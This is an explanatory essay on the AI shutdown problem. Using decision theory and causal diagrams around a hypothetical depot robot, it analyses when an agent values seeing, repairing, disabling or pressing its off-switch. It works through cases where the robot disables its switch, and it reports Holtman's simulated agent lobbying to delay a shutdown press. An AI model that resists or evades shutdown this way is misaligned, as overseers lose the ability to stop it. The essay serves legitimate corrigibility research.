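# The value of information about an off-switch, and when it gives an agent a reason to keep the switch observable

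## What is the shutdown problem, and what can an agent be unsure of about its off-switch?

An off-switch is a device, such as a physical button, a typed command or a message in a chat window, that lets a human tell an artificial agent to stop, or stop it outright. An agent here is any system that chooses its actions to pursue a goal. The shutdown problem is how to build an agent that does useful work and still lets people switch it off. Researchers have studied it since the mid-2010s. Most of their work concerns the agent's power to interfere with the switch, but a smaller body of work starts from what the agent doesn't know. An agent may not know whether anyone has pressed its switch, or what the person who pressed it wanted, and if it guesses wrong about either, it may do badly at its goal.

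### Why a fixed goal gives an agent a reason to stay on

Both lines of work use decision theory's model of an agent. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how good that outcome is by the agent's own standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximiser picks the act with the highest expected utility. The machine doesn't need to have feelings for this model to apply. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, suggests that readers who object to the idea of a machine "wanting" something can instead imagine one that acts as though it wanted it, and the arguments still hold.

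Suppose a robot in a parcel depot has a utility equal to the number of parcels it has sorted by evening. If nobody interferes, it sorts 100. It gives a one-in-five chance to the foreman pressing its switch at midday, when it will have sorted 40. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. If it first jams the switch, which takes the time it needs to sort five parcels, it sorts 95 for certain. So it jams the switch, and it would do so as long as jamming took less time than sorting 12 parcels. It does this only to sort more parcels, and places no value on its own survival. The foreman may have an excellent reason to stop it, such as that it is crushing the boxes, but the robot's calculation leaves that reason out because crushed boxes don't affect its utility.

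Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that an agent with almost any utility function can usually get more of what it values if it keeps running. This argument matters only for agents that know about the off-switch and can do something about it. Thornley contrasts such agents with MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that does not know people could shut it down and has no way to prevent them.

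There are exceptions. If pressing the switch brought in a faster robot, the parcel counter would want it pressed. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) bases a safety proposal on such an exception. Designers would give an AI the goal of pressing a shutdown button, lock the button in a safe, and offer access in exchange for useful work. If the AI learned to hack the safe, it would switch itself off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a more general objection. An agent may have many goals, and respect for human preferences may be among them. Showing that staying on would help with one goal doesn't settle what the agent will do on balance, which also depends on its other goals and how much weight each has. This seems right about what the argument proves, but it doesn't solve the problem at the depot, where the designers left out of the robot's utility the thing that would one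 day make the foreman want to stop it.

### The five desiderata, and corrigibility

Soares and colleagues model the problem in three steps. The agent acts once. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation that shows which. Finally the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function that is their first stab at writing down what they want, and which they don't trust, and another that rewards shutting down. They must combine the two so that the resulting agent meets five desiderata:

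1. It has an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only if they too obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises the programmers' first utility function.

The second and third are hard to satisfy together. Suppose the depot's engineers stop counting parcels once the foreman has pressed, and give the robot a fixed award for shutting down instead. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 80 plus a fifth of the award. If the award is under 75, that is less than the 95 the robot expects from jamming, so it still jams the switch. If the award is over 100, the robot does better with a press than without one, so it has a reason to provoke the foreman into pressing.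 Between 75 and 100, the robot loses enough by jamming to deter it, though a way of jamming that lost less would bring the motive back. Soares and colleagues prove in general that an agent will give something up to prevent a press if the award is too low, and to cause one if it is too high. In their simple case, both motives vanish when the award equals what the agent could have got by carrying on. That balance is hard to keep as the agent's prospects change, and in 2015 they knew of no design that met all five desiderata.

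Later papers reach different conclusions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims a method that meets the first three and the fifth for any starting goal, with an extension for the fourth. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a proof that no single numerical reward, summed over time, can meet all five across a certain class of decision problems. Both claims can be true because the class is demanding. It includes problems in which the agent can rewire its own reward to a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward. The field has not agreed on a solution, and *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) introduces the problem as one that there are theoretical reasons to expect to be hard.

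Soares and colleagues study the button as a small model of a broader property they call corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists many kinds of outside correction. It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. It also tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.

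Repair of the off-switch has had less attention than the rest. Thornley mentions it in a footnote as something that corrigibility demands beyond his own problem, and Thorstad puts it outside the scope of his paper. The five desiderata don't include it either, so an agent could apparently satisfy them all and leave a severed cable unrepaired. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, comes closer. It aims for an agent that wants the switch to keep existing and working, even when the agent could rewrite itself, and that wants neither to cause a press nor to prevent one. An agent that depends on the switch for information it lacks might have its own reason to repair the cable.

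### What the agent may not know

Many city buses have a switch roughly like this. A passenger pushes a button on a pole, a bell rings in the cab, and the driver pulls in at the next stop.

The driver may not know whether anybody has pressed the button. The engine is loud, a lorry is passing, and the driver has just heard something that could have been the bell. Noise can make the signal that reaches the cab differ from what the passenger did. This never happens in the model of Soares and colleagues, where the agent's observation always shows whether the programmers have pressed the button. A deployed agent has no such guarantee, because a stop command can sit in a queue or arrive on a channel that the agent isn't reading.

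An agent may also be unsure what a press of its off-switch reveals about the preferences of the person who pressed it, just as a bus driver who hears the bell may not know whether somebody wants to get off or a child is playing with the button. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is a credible signal that carrying on may end very badly, and that the agent should raise its probability of such an ending. A commenter on *A pedagogical guide to corrigibility* adds that the request is evidence that the agent has misjudged what people want only if the agent didn't force them to make it. If a driver brakes so hard that passengers grab at the buttons, she learns nothing from the bell about where they want to get off. The off-switch game, a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, grew out of this kind of uncertainty about human preferences.

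The driver may also doubt whether the bell works. If the bus has passed six stops in silence, either nobody wanted to get off or a wire has come loose. This doubt makes silence weaker evidence that nobody has pushed the button. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody pushes the button between any two stops, and that a broken bell never rings. If the driver starts this stretch thinking there is a 10% chance that the bell is broken, silence leaves a 4% chance that somebody has pushed the button (0.03 out of 0.73). If she starts at 50%, silence leaves a chance of about 18% (0.15 out of 0.85). For Thornley, a shutdown button does its job if it always works, humans can press it whenever they want to, and the agent always responds. An agent that is willing to comply may still be unsure whether the first condition holds.

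The remedies differ too. A driver who missed a sound can glance in the mirror, and one who can't interpret the bell can ask. A driver who doesn't know whether the bell works has to try it, perhaps at the terminus when the bus is empty. This kind of test is awkward for an artificial agent because it would have to press its own shutdown button, and on a strict reading the third desideratum rules out any incentive to do so.

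### What it is worth to find out

The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after an observation minus the expected utility of choosing without it. Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* with Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. A weather forecast is valuable to him because he can water more when it will be sunny and less when it will rain, which saves water and keeps the grass greener. Knowing whether the newspaper arrived this morning has no value for this decision, because it wouldn't change how he waters. According to a short wiki entry, *Value of information*, the quantity depends on how likely the information is to change the decision and how much better the changed decision would be. If Mr Jones is going to water the same amount whatever the weather, even a perfect forecast has no value to him.

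Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, trace the value of information to work by Howard in 1966 and give a precise test for it, which amounts to checking whether letting the decision-maker see a variable raises the best expected utility it can attain. They apply the test only to variables that the decision doesn't affect. The weather meets this condition, but an off-switch only sometimes does. The robot can learn whether the foreman pressed the switch a minute ago but can't change that, while what it does now may affect whether he presses it in the next minute.

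A variable has value of control if the decision-maker would gain by setting it. This is the framework's counterpart to value of information. Mr Jones would gain by setting the weather, but he can't, so he just reads forecasts. A control incentive is a reason to change the switch's state, as opposed to a reason to learn it. It matters in practice when the agent can also reach the switch, as the depot robot can.

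Here, a switch is observable if the agent can easily learn its true state through a working signal. How well the human can observe the agent is a separate matter, and it determines whether the human will press the switch at the right moment. *Corrigibility Transformation* cites Carey and Everitt's 2023 requirement that an agent keep the human informed enough to request shutdown when shutdown would be beneficial. An agent could have good reason to keep its own information about the switch accurate without having any reason to keep the human informed.

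An agent may be unsure whether someone has pressed its off-switch, or what a press would mean. The central claim is that it can expect to do better by finding out before it acts, if the answer could change what it does and is easy enough to get. This can give it a reason to keep the switch observable, with the wiring and the signal in working order. The main doubt is that an agent could want to know the state of the switch without wanting to leave the switch alone.

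Two blog posts about stop-button designs give concrete examples of this doubt. *Stop button* predicts that its proposed agent would build an elaborate system to observe whether people want to press the button. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes a design that its author has since marked obsolete. An agent with this design would accept a small loss to learn whether anyone has pressed its button, and another to fix the circuit breaker that the button needs to work. It would have no strong reason not to press the button itself, and wouldn't bother to step around a button left on the floor.

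## How much is it worth to an agent to see whether its switch has been pressed?

The value to an agent of checking its off-switch before it acts depends on how likely the switch is to have been pressed, how much stopping after a press is worth to the agent, and how reliable the signal is.

### The formula, and why free information doesn't hurt

Suppose an agent has to choose one action and doesn't know which of several states the world is in. Let P(s) be the probability it gives to state s, and u(a, s) the utility of action a in that state. If it chooses at once, the best expected utility it can get is

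maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s).

This is the expected utility of the action that looks best on what it knows so far. Now suppose that the agent first makes an observation, which can come out in several ways. After a result e it revises its probabilities to P(s | e), the probability of s given e, and picks the action that now looks best. Beforehand it doesn't know which result it will get, so it averages over them:

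Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s).

The value of information is what remains after subtracting the expected utility of choosing at once from this average.

The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that the difference is never negative if the observation is free. Let b be the action the agent would choose without looking. The agent can still choose b after seeing any result e, so the best action given e has at least as high an expected utility as b does given e. This holds for every e, so it also holds on average. The average for the best actions is the expected utility of looking first. The average for b is its expected utility before looking, because the probabilities P(s | e), weighted by P(e), add up to P(s). So looking first is at least as good as choosing b at once, and it is strictly better if some result with positive probability would make another action better than b.

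Others found this before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Blackwell, Savage and Howard proved similar results between 1931 and the early 1970s.

The theorem needs several assumptions, most of which Neth (2025) sets out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*:

- The agent maximises expected utility, and is certain that it will still do so after looking.
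- It is certain that it will update by conditionalisation, which means that on learning e it adopts P(s | e) as its new probability for each s.
- The possible results form a partition. Exactly one of them is true, and the agent learns which.
- Looking is free. For Neth this means that it leaves the agent's options and utilities as they were and changes only its probabilities.
- Neither the agent's choice nor the act of looking has any bearing on which state the world is in.

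The conclusion of Good's theorem is false without the theorem's assumptions, as the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out. An agent may then have reason to refuse free information.

### A robot that may have missed a press

The robot in the parcel depot has spent the last hour in a corner from which it can't see its off-switch. It gives probability p to the foreman having pressed the switch in that time, and it must now decide whether to work for the rest of the shift or stop. The engineers have replaced its old parcel-counting utility with this one:

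| | Nobody has pressed | The foreman has pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 0 |
| Stop | 0 | c |

The robot gains c by stopping when the foreman wants it to. It can find out whether the switch has been pressed, but it can't cause or undo a press, and it has no option to disable the switch.

Suppose the probability that the foreman has pressed the switch is p = 0.1. The robot gets c = 10 if it works when the switch hasn't been pressed or stops when it has, and 0 otherwise. Without looking, it expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 from working and 0.1 × 10 = 1 from stopping, so it works. If it can look, it gets 10 whether or not the switch has been pressed, so looking is worth 10 − 9 = 1.

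In general, a robot that works without looking at the switch gets 10(1 − p) on average, and one that stops without looking gets pc. A robot that looks averages the sum of the two, because it works if the switch hasn't been pressed and stops if it has. A robot that doesn't look can average at most the larger amount, so looking is worth the smaller of pc and 10(1 − p).

This value approaches 0 as p nears 0 or 1. With c = 10, it peaks at 5 when p = 0.5, where the robot has no idea whether the foreman has pressed the switch. When presses are rare, looking is worth very little. At p = 0.001, it is worth 0.01, a thousandth of a shift's work. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the motive will keep an agent attentive to its off-switch, because people install off-switches for events they expect to be rare.

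A larger c makes up for some of this. At p = 0.1, looking is worth a tenth of c until c reaches 90. At that point, working blind and stopping blind are each worth 9, and looking adds another 9. Raising c further doesn't make looking more valuable, because a blind robot would now stop. Looking would only tell it whether it could safely work, which would gain it at most 9. A c above 10 would also give the robot a motive to provoke a press if it could, just as too high an award for shutting down did.

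At c = 90, looking doubles the robot's expected utility from 9 to 18, which is the largest gain possible. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of information as the largest factor by which an observation could multiply the decision-maker's expected payoff, if payoffs could be any non-negative numbers. In its example, a buyer who can't tell a good used car from a bad one could pay for an inspection. The buyer should buy the good car and decline the bad one, but without an inspection must make the same choice for both, so the factor is two. The robot's problem has the same structure. With p = 0.1 and c = 10, looking multiplies the robot's expected utility by only 10/9.

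If c is zero or less, looking at the switch is worth nothing to the robot, because it gains nothing by stopping even when it knows the switch has been pressed. Its motive to look comes entirely from the value that its designers or its training have given to stopping.

### A signal that may be wrong

An agent usually sees a signal from its switch, such as a lamp or a message, and the signal can be wrong. Suppose a lamp on the robot's panel shows the true state of the switch with probability q, whether or not the switch has been pressed. Let q be at least one half, since if the lamp were usually wrong, the robot could assume the opposite of what it showed.

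With p = 0.1 and c = 10, a robot that follows the lamp gets 10 when the lamp is right and nothing when it is wrong, so its expected payoff is 10q. Working without consulting the lamp has an expected payoff of 9. The lamp is therefore worth 10q − 9 if q is more than 0.9. If q is 0.9 or less, the robot ignores the lamp, which is then worth nothing.

At q = 0.95 the lamp is worth 0.5. The robot catches a press 9.5% of the time, which gains it 0.95 on average, and stops without a press 4.5% of the time, which loses it 0.45 on average. Good's theorem is about expectations, so a robot that looks at the lamp may still do worse on a particular day than one that doesn't.

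At q = 0.8 the lamp is right four times out of five, but the robot should still ignore it. When the lamp lights, the foreman has pressed the switch only 31% of the time (0.08 out of 0.26), and the rest are false alarms. Working then yields 6.9 on average and stopping yields 3.1, so the robot keeps working with the lamp lit. Its reasoning is sound, and it isn't resisting shutdown in any ordinary sense, because it thinks the switch probably hasn't been pressed.

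When c = 10, a signal has value only if it is right more often than the robot's best guess without it. If the foreman presses the switch once in a hundred shifts, a robot that always guesses "no press" is right 99% of the time, so a lamp that is right 95% of the time has no value. When the lamp lights, there is only a 16% chance that the foreman has pressed the switch. Engineers who want the robot to obey this lamp could raise c above 52.

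They could also cut the false alarms, which helps more than a single accuracy figure would suggest. With p = 0.1 and c = 10 again, suppose that the lamp never lights without a press but fails to light for four presses in ten. A lit lamp now proves that the switch has been pressed, so the robot stops when it sees one and otherwise works, as it would have done without the lamp. This lamp is worth 0.6, more than one that is right 95% of the time in both states. Any lamp that sometimes lights after a press and never lights without one has some value to this robot.

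No signal of the press, including these lamps, can be worth more than a clear view of the switch, which is worth 1 here. By Good's theorem, a robot that has read the lamp can't expect to lose by also seeing the switch for free, and once it has seen the switch, it learns nothing more from the lamp. This upper limit has an older name, the value of clairvoyance, which *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) uses for the value of information in general.

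### What looking may cost

If looking reduces the robot's payoff by k, it should look when k is less than the value of looking. Suppose it can walk across the depot to inspect the switch, and the walk reduces its payoff by 0.3. With no lamp to go by, it walks, because knowing for certain whether the switch has been pressed is worth 1 to it.

With a free lamp that is right 95% of the time, the robot inspects the switch only when the lamp is lit. When the lamp is dark, the chance of a press is about 0.6%, so an inspection is worth only 0.06 and the robot doesn't make one. When the lamp is lit, the chance of a press is 68%. Without an inspection the robot would stop, and stopping would be wrong 32% of the time, so an inspection is worth 3.2. This policy yields about 9.9 on average, against 9.7 for always inspecting and 9.5 for trusting the lamp. If the foreman pressed the switch and the lamp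 lit, he would see the robot come over to check before it stopped. The robot would never check whether a dark lamp had missed a press, because its payoffs give it little reason to, although for the foreman a missed press may be the worse mistake.

A signal is worth less if it arrives late. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over the shift and a perfect signal arrives halfway through. The robot earns 4.5 on average in the first half, before the signal, and 5 in the second, so the signal is worth 0.5, half of what it would have been worth at the start. If the foreman pressed the switch because of damage the robot does in its first ten minutes, and stopping later gains nothing, a signal halfway through is worth nothing.

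An agent does better by looking at its switch, then, if all of the following hold:

1. *The payoff depends on the switch's real state.* A robot that counts parcels, and gets 10 for working whether or not the foreman has pressed, has no use for the information. Nor does it help if the payoff depends on a record of the press. If the robot loses utility only when its log shows that a signal reached it, then receiving the signal changes its payoff, so looking isn't free in Good's sense and the robot may prefer not to look.
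2. *The best action differs between the states.* If working after a press yielded 6 and stopping yielded 5, a press would be bad news for the robot but wouldn't change what it did.
3. *The signal can change the choice.* It must be accurate enough, given how likely a press already seemed, that the agent would act differently after at least one of the possible readings.
4. *It arrives in time*, while the action is still open and still matters.
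5. *It costs less than it is worth.*

These conditions overlap somewhat, because a signal can't change a robot's choice if the same action is best whether or not the switch has been pressed. But engineers have to meet them through different parts of the design. The utility function determines the payoffs, and the sensor and wiring determine the signal's accuracy. The signal's timing and the resources needed to check it depend mostly on the switch's location and how often the robot can check it.

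### Testing for value with a diagram

Engineers often don't know the numbers, but they may still know what affects what, which is enough to answer some questions. A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Its nodes are decisions, utilities, and everything else. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. In the robot's diagram, arrows run from the press to the lamp, from the lamp to the decision, and from the decision to the utility. Another arrow runs directly from the press to the utility, because what the robot gains by working or stopping depends on whether the foreman has pressed the switch.

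The test for value of information asks whether a variable could tell the agent anything about its utility that it doesn't already know. To answer this, one follows paths through the diagram, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether each path is open. There are two rules, which together define what the literature calls d-separation:

- If a path runs through a variable in a chain (A → B → C) or out of it in both directions (A ← B → C), knowing B closes the path. Anyone who already knows B learns nothing more about C from A along it.
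- If two arrows meet at a variable (A → B ← C), the path is closed to begin with, and knowing B, or one of its effects, opens it.

The second rule is less intuitive. Knowing whether a car's battery is flat gives no information about how much fuel it has. But if the car won't start and the battery turns out to be fine, an empty tank becomes more likely.

The test for whether a variable is worth observing starts by adding an arrow from it to the decision, if there isn't one already. The variable passes if it has a path to a utility that the decision can affect, and that path stays open given the decision and everything else the agent observes. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proved that, for problems with a single decision, no test that uses only the diagram can do better. If there is no open path, the variable has no value in any problem with that diagram. If there is one, the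 variable has positive value in at least one such problem. Earlier work had established the first result. The second was harder to prove because a variable can be informative about utility without helping the agent choose. For every diagram with an open path, they constructed a problem in which the agent does worse without the observation.

For the depot robot, the press passes the test because an arrow leads directly from it to the utility. The lamp also passes, because a path runs from it back to the press and on to the utility. If the robot could also see the press, that path would close and the lamp would be useless. For the parcel-counting robot, no arrow leads from the press to the utility, so the only path from the lamp to the utility runs through the decision, which closes it. That robot cannot gain by looking at the lamp, however accurate the lamp is or however likely a press is.

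The test also picks out the condition of the lamp's wiring. The wiring and the press both affect the lamp, so two arrows meet there. Seeing the lamp opens the path from the wiring through the lamp to the press, and from there to the utility. A robot that can't see the lamp gains nothing from knowing about the wiring.

Suppose that the wiring is sound with probability 0.8 and loose otherwise. The lamp is always right if the wiring is sound, but lights or stays dark at random if it is loose. Overall the lamp is right 90% of the time, so with p = 0.1 and c = 10, seeing the lamp alone is worth nothing. Knowing only the condition of the wiring is also worth nothing. But a robot that knows both can trust the lamp when the wiring is sound and ignore it when the wiring is loose. It expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, which is 0.8 more than it could get with either piece of information alone. So an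 agent can have a good reason to inspect its wiring even if it currently has no reason to heed the signal.

A diagram can't show how much anything is worth. The robot's diagram is the same whether c is 10 or 0 and whether a press is likely or very rare, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the strengths of different incentives. The diagram also needs the right arrows. An engineer who leaves out the arrow from the press to the utility, or adds one that doesn't belong, will still get a definite answer, but it will apply to a different robot.

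### Material observations

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls an observation material if the agent's highest attainable expected utility would be lower without it. The agent must therefore use a material observation to behave optimally. For the depot robot, a lamp that is right 95% of the time is material but one that is right 85% of the time is not, although the robot sees both equally well. Unlike value of information, which is an amount and can apply to a variable the agent can't yet see, materiality is a yes-or-no property of something the agent already observes.

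Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) draw a consequence for safety in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. If a human's corrective instruction, such as a press of the switch, doesn't affect any material observation, then at least one optimal policy ignores the instruction. The agent may therefore do as well as it possibly can by carrying on, even if the human presses the switch and the signal arrives.

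In the opposite case, a variable influences the decision under every optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive, and they suggest that designers may want an AI system to have one for its shutdown button. A response incentive requires more than value of information. If someone cuts the cable between the depot's switch and the lamp, and the robot has no other way to learn of a press, it can't respond to one, even though knowing about the press would still be worth 1 to it.

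### When there is more than one decision

When an agent makes many decisions over a day, the value of looking at its switch now depends on what it can do later. If the depot robot can look at noon, and nothing it does before noon matters, there is no point in looking at nine. This also complicates the proof. The problems that Everitt and colleagues constructed for a single decision may no longer be sufficient, because the agent can pick up at a later decision the information that was supposed to be valuable for an earlier one.

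van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, got round this for a large class of diagrams. A diagram is soluble if the agent can take its decisions in some order and find the best rule for each without knowing which rules it followed earlier. This is true of any agent that remembers everything it has seen and done, and of some that forget. The test is to delete arrows into decisions that can't carry useful information, one at a time, since deleting one can make another useless, until no more can go. An arrow from a chance event that survives carries valuable information in at least one problem with that diagram, and an arrow that doesn't survive never does.

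They left out arrows from the agent's own past decisions, for which the test can give the wrong answer. An agent that decided in advance what it would do this morning doesn't need to remember this afternoon what it did. They also applied the test to a model in which a human suggests an action to an AI system at every step, and found that the human's orders can be valuable to the system as information about what it should aim for. Pressing an off-switch is an order of this kind.

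Agents that forget something important are harder to analyse. Suppose the robot loses its memory every night. In the evening it sees whether the foreman has pressed the switch, and it can hang a card on its charger. In the morning it can't see the switch and must guess whether it was pressed. It scores 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, and both states are equally likely. If the robot can see the charger in the morning, it can hang the card only after a press and score 1 every time. If it can't, it averages 0.5. Here the robot does gain by knowing what it did, because it used its own action to store what it saw. Carey and colleagues analyse a problem with this structure that earlier tests had left undecided. They start from the most powerful test then available for forgetful agents, which Lee and Bareinboim published in 2020, and prove that one of its conditions is necessary. In 2024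 it was still unknown whether the whole test identified every observation that an agent could ignore without loss.

Even where a test exists, calculating how much an observation could be worth in the worst case may take a lot of computing. Berker and colleagues prove that deciding whether their ratio for perfect information reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, even for an agent that forgets nothing, so no known method is fast in every case. They show that the same problem for the value of remembering is harder still, under standard assumptions. The ratio for perfect information becomes tractable when the agent never has to tell more than a few situations apart at once.

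These results are for someone, such as a designer, who doesn't know the agent's payoffs and wants a limit that holds whatever they are. An agent that knows its payoffs and forgets nothing can simply calculate how much better its best plan is with the observation than without it.

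## When does an agent that wants to see its switch protect it, and when does it disable it?

So far the robot in the parcel depot could find out about a press but couldn't prevent one. Now suppose that any press is still to come. The robot comes on duty at nine, and there is a chance p = 0.1 that the foreman will press the switch at ten, just before the day's parcels arrive. The payoffs are as before: 10 for working if he hasn't pressed, c for stopping if he has, and 0 for the wrong choice in either case. Pressing the switch lights a lamp rather than cutting the power, and the robot then decides whether to stop. But at nine the robot can now disable the switch, which reduces its payoff by k and prevents the foreman from pressing it.

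### When disabling beats watching

A robot that leaves the switch alone and watches a reliable lamp can expect 10(1 − p) + pc. A robot that disables the switch works all day and gets 10 − k. Disabling is therefore better when

p(10 − c) > k.

The left side is the robot's expected loss from a press, which is the probability of a press times the difference in payoff between a day's work and an obedient stop. With c = 2 and k = 0.5, watching yields 9.2 and disabling yields 9.5, so the robot disables the switch. If the switch stayed live and the robot couldn't see the lamp, it would work blind and expect 9, so seeing the lamp is worth 0.2, which is too little to make the robot keep the switch.

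If the foreman did press the switch, this robot would obey, because stopping would then get it 2 and working would get it nothing. Thorstad thinks that arguments for shutdown resistance overlook this kind of obedience. His dog would rather eat what it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when told to, so its preference depends on whether it has heard the order. The robot with c = 2 has the same kind of preference, and it disables the switch at nine because nobody has given it an order yet. Similarly, a dog that drops things on command may still learn to stay out of earshot. Thorstad also argues that an agent that cares about people's preferences would object to evading their orders as such. At the depot, this aversion would add to k, and if it added more than 0.3, the robot would leave the switch alone.

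The robot may also be able to press the switch itself. We assume that this also reduces the payoff by 0.5, and that a press has the same effect whoever makes it.

| c | Watch the lamp | Disable the switch | Press the switch itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 11 | 9.5 | 19.5 |

Watching is best when c lies between 5 and about 10.6. The range extends much further below 10 than above it because the foreman would press the switch on only one day in ten. Disabling the switch changes the outcome only on that day, while pressing it changes the outcome on the other nine.

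The lower limit is an instance of Theorem 1 of Soares and colleagues, their result about awards that are too low. Let χ be the normal utility that an action to prevent a press costs the agent, δ the amount by which the action lowers the chance of a press, v the normal utility it leaves the agent if no press comes, and P₀ the chance of no press if the agent leaves the switch alone. The agent prefers the action whenever the award for shutting down is below

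ζ = v − P₀χ/δ.

Disabling the depot's switch leaves v = 9.5, with P₀ = 0.9, χ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, so ζ = 9.5 − 4.5 = 5. Theorem 2 covers awards that are too high. In the paper's model, the upper limit at the depot would be 10 rather than 10.6. The robot in that model incurs an action's cost only if the switch stays unpressed, so a robot that ensures the switch is pressed never incurs it.

The safe range narrows toward 10 as tampering lowers the agent's payoff by less. If disabling and pressing each lower it by 0.05, the range runs from 9.5 to about 10.06. Thornley's theorem on shutdown covers the limiting case, in which the agent has no preference among these actions in themselves. The theorem uses weaker assumptions than expected utility, and Thorstad restates it for an agent that can leave a button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. The agent reliably prevents a press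 if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, reliably causes a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one, and leaves the button alone only if it is exactly indifferent between the two.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives its agent the same two moves, called BLOCK and CAUSE, and requires that BLOCK never be worth choosing when the human wants a shutdown. It also treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose utility doesn't depend on the current task. With ordinary utilities these two requirements conflict, because the value of c that stops the agent from interfering depends on how much the task is worth. Non-Archimedean utilities, in which one consideration can outweigh any finite amount of another, can satisfy both.

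Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent with both incentives. It runs a car factory for 25 time steps. A petrol car earns it 2 until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 after that, while an electric car always earns 1. In any step, the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. If it doesn't lobby, people press the button after six steps. The agent lobbied for delay in every run where lobbying had any effect, and where lobbying worked best, nobody pressed the button within the 25 steps. Whenever people did press it, the agent immediately changed to building electric cars.

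Holtman then varied what an electric car earned after the press. At 0.5, the agent lobbied in every step to delay the press. It lobbied less at 1 and 1.5, stopped at 2, and at 2.5 lobbied for the press to come sooner. The 2 matches what a petrol car had earned before the press, just as c = 10 matches a day's work. Holtman points out that the designers would have to build in this exact balance before starting the agent. If people chose the figure when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby over that choice too.

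### How information and control compete

The option to disable the switch changes what the lamp is worth. With c = 2, the robot disables the switch whether or not it can see the lamp, and gets 9.5 either way. The lamp is therefore worth nothing to it, though it would be worth 0.2 if the robot couldn't disable the switch. With c = 10, the robot leaves the switch alone as long as the lamp works, but the lamp is worth only 0.5, half of what it would be worth if the robot couldn't disable the switch. This is because, without the lamp, the robot would disable the switch and get 9.5 instead of working blind for 9. For any c up to 10, the lamp can't be worth more than k, so being able to disable the switch at little loss weakens the robot's motive to watch it, even if the robot never disables it.

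It follows that a dead lamp can make a robot dangerous when it wasn't before. The robot with c = 10 has nothing against stopping, and it disables the switch only to get rid of the doubt about whether it should. If it can repair the lamp at a cost of r, it gets 10 − r by doing so, and it chooses repair as long as r is less than 0.5. With c = 8, an obedient stop is worth a little less to it than a day's work, so it repairs the lamp only if r is less than 0.3. In general, repair beats disabling when

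r + p(10 − c) < k,

and it beats working blind when r is less than the value of looking. Engineers can act on each term in this inequality. They can make the lamp easy to mend and the switch hard to reach, and they can bring c closer to 10.

Advance warning of a press can instead help a robot disable its switch. Suppose a camera over the foreman's door would show the robot with c = 2 whether he was on his way to the switch, in time for the robot to disable it. The robot would then disable the switch only on the days he was coming, losing 0.5 on those days, and would expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9.5 = 9.95. That is 0.45 more than it gets by disabling the switch every morning, so the camera is worth up to 0.45 to the robot. An engineer who noticed the robot improving its view of the foreman couldn't tell from this alone whether it meant to obey him or to disable the switch before he reached it.

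Value of information and value of control can overlap, because an agent may want to change something only to get better information. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, separate such cases from incentives for direct control. Their example is a system that uses a fitness tracker's step count to recommend how many calories a person should eat. The system would gain if the person exercised more, because exercise improves fitness whatever the system recommends. It would also gain from upgrading the tracker's firmware, but only because a more accurate step count would let it give better advice.

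In the diagram, an agent may want direct control of a variable if arrows lead from it to the utility without passing through the agent's decision. If the arrows reach the utility only through the decision, any gain from changing the variable comes from better information. At the depot, the lamp's wiring affects the payoff only through what the robot decides, so a robot with press-based payoffs that works on the wiring does so for information. The press has its own arrow to the payoff, which can make a press worth controlling as well as worth knowing about. A diagram with this arrow therefore can't rule out a control incentive, but specific numerical values can, as they do at c = 10 with a reliable lamp.

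An agent can benefit from seeing some variables but not from changing them. Everitt and colleagues mention dirty gym clothes, which are evidence of exercise, although dirtying them some other way makes nobody fitter. Similarly, if the foreman noted every press in his logbook, the robot would gain from reading it but not from forging an entry, as long as its payoff depended on what the foreman did and not on what the logbook recorded.

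### Utility from the press, or from the sight of it

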